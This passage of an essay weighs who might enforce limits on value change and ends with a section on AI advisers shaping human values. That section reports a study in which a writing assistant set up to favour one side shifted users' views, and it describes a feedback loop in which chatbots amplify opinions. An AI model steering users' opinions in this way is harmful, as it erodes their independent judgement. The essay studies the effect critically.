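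They suggest that two biases together produce the illusion. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, and the news supplies plenty of it, so the present looks bad. But bad memories fade or lose their emotional force faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. If this explanation is right, the perceived decline should disappear when people judge a time they can't remember. In one study, Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at different times, and apparently thought the decline began around the time they themselves were born. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.05 for forty years before their birth, 5.14 for twenty years before, 5.13 for the year they were born, 4.96 for the year they turned 20, and 4.27 for 2021.

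The explanation also predicts that people should see less decline among those they know well, since they hear more good things about them. In fact, participants thought the people they had known since 2005 had improved. Mastroianni and Gilbert admit this doesn't prove their explanation, because people could have other reasons to think well of their friends.

A feeling that hardly varies over 70 years is very weak evidence of whether a particular change is bad. But the study doesn't show that every fear about changing values is mistaken. It mainly covered everyday kindness and honesty, and Hanson doesn't claim that people have stopped, for example, letting strangers go ahead of them in queues. The study left out subjects whose moral importance people disagree about, such as going to church.

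People can also be too pleased with the changes that produced their own values. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that modern people got their values from the modern world, so it is not surprising that they think history has moved in the right direction. Someone who sets a limit on change should therefore distrust both her fear of further change and her approval of the changes that shaped her.

### Who would enforce it?

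A government can influence values by deciding what schools teach, which ways of life are legal, and who may use drugs or gene editing to alter desires, though it can't order people to care about something. Any constraint gives someone control over these means. Carlsmith discusses a warning about such control from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which imagines a generation that could give its descendants whatever values it liked. Later generations would have better machines but less power, because their ancestors would already have decided what they would use the machines for. Carlsmith adds that a democratic decision wouldn't solve this, because the people who came later would far outnumber the voters.

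**Small trials** need the least control. A town or a group of volunteers tries a new rule, and others copy it if they like the result. The state only has to protect people who want to leave and stop the group from harming anyone else. But somebody has to decide what counts as success, and the trial will favour that person's values. In the town that kept Sunday as a day of rest, the shopkeepers would measure trade, while the churchgoers would measure attendance. If participants can decide whether to stay, nobody has to choose one measure for everyone. Trials also take a long time when the effects are slow to appear. It takes at least twenty years to learn how a new way of raising children affects them as adults.

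**Slower change** usually depends on courts and constitutions. Sweden's parliament, for example, must approve a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. The delay protects a country against brief enthusiasms, but it also favours the values already in the law and makes the people harmed by that law wait. Fixed stopping points, like Gandhi's limit of five pills, favour the values of whoever chose the limit.

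MacAskill suggests a milder version, commitments that expire. His example is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, whose first agreements in 1964 were explicitly temporary, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. A society that didn't know whether to let parents edit their children's temperaments could ban it for 20 years, after which supporters of the ban would have to win the argument again. In the council's terms, an expiry date reduces the harm from a wrong refusal. MacAskill concedes that groups might spend huge sums fighting for influence as the date approached. He also worries, in discussing the rights of AI systems, that people get used to arrangements that benefit them and then don't want to change them.

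**Cultural variety** limits the damage of any one mistake. It may need no enforcement if groups leave one another alone, but a successful group may absorb the rest. MacAskill considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson's objection applies fully here, because whoever enforced such rules would have power over every country. Groups that differ from one another may also allow little variety among their own members. If outsiders leave the Greek farmer's village alone, they protect both its customs and the husbands' power to keep them. The farmer's wife gains from the variety only if she can leave, and an outsider may have to enforce her right to do so.

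**Prediction markets** are Hanson's own proposal. Under his system, futarchy, people vote on what they want, and speculators bet on how to get it. Suppose the goal is to reach another star by 2500, and a contract pays $100 if that happens. Speculators trade it in two markets, one that applies if the government adopts a policy and one that applies if it doesn't. If the price is $12 with the policy and $10 without it, speculators think the policy raises the chance of success from about 10 to 12 per cent. The government then adopts the policy, and the trades in the no-policy market are cancelled.

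In his Overcoming Bias post on moral fashion, Hanson suggests tying such a government to a permanent goal, such as how soon we get to the stars. Speculators would expect a collapse of civilisation to delay this, so they would favour policies against whatever changes in values made a collapse more likely. But few people will tie up money for centuries, because at 3 per cent interest, $100 paid in 200 years is worth about 27 cents today. Speculators could still profit by selling their contracts after a few years, but then they would partly be betting on what later speculators will think.

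The government would enforce this system by following the prices, which would entrench the goal its choosers had picked. Every other value would become a means to that goal. If a cruel empire would reach the stars ten years sooner than a free society, speculators should bet on policies that lead to the empire. Voters could choose a broader goal that included freedom, but they would have to say exactly how to measure freedom for the next few centuries. Hanson himself doubts that people would feel committed enough to such a goal to endure the pain of pursuing it.

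Of these four, small trials with a right to leave and commitments with an expiry date seem the safest, because they make it easiest to correct both kinds of error. Neither is enough for a change that spreads everywhere before anyone can compare the results.

### When the adviser shapes the values

Dearnaley worries partly that AI could produce such a change. He compares an AI that serves human values to a self-driving car that goes whichever way a weather vane on its front points. The car's movement changes the wind on the vane. In the same way, an AI that gives people what they want also influences what they want next, even if nobody intended it to. He doubts the AI could avoid this by working out how people's values would have developed without AI, because by then AI would be part of almost everything they did.

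There is some early evidence of such an effect. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey also moved towards it.

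*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, is about a feedback loop in this influence. Language models learn from what people write, repeat it to their users, and then learn from what those users write next. Suppose Ruth is 60 per cent confident that eating meat is wrong, based on what her neighbours think. She asks a chatbot that learned its opinion from the same neighbours. If she mistakes its answer for an independent opinion that is right 60 per cent of the time, her confidence rises to 69 per cent. If her neighbours do the same, and she then makes the same mistake with a new model trained on what they all write, her confidence rises to 77 per cent, although nobody has any new evidence.

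Qiu and colleagues tested the idea with simulations and records of real ChatGPT conversations. They found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. That is consistent with the loop, but new versions may also have attracted different users or different kinds of work. Less variety in what people type to a chatbot also doesn't show that they have fewer values.

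The company that trains a model is in the best position to break the loop, for example by having the model tell Ruth where its opinion came from. But the company would also be choosing which values the model passes on. MacAskill expects companies to prefer models that make predictable moral judgements, keep to the status quo and avoid controversy. If he is right, millions of people will hear from their advisers the values that were safest for the company when it trained the model.
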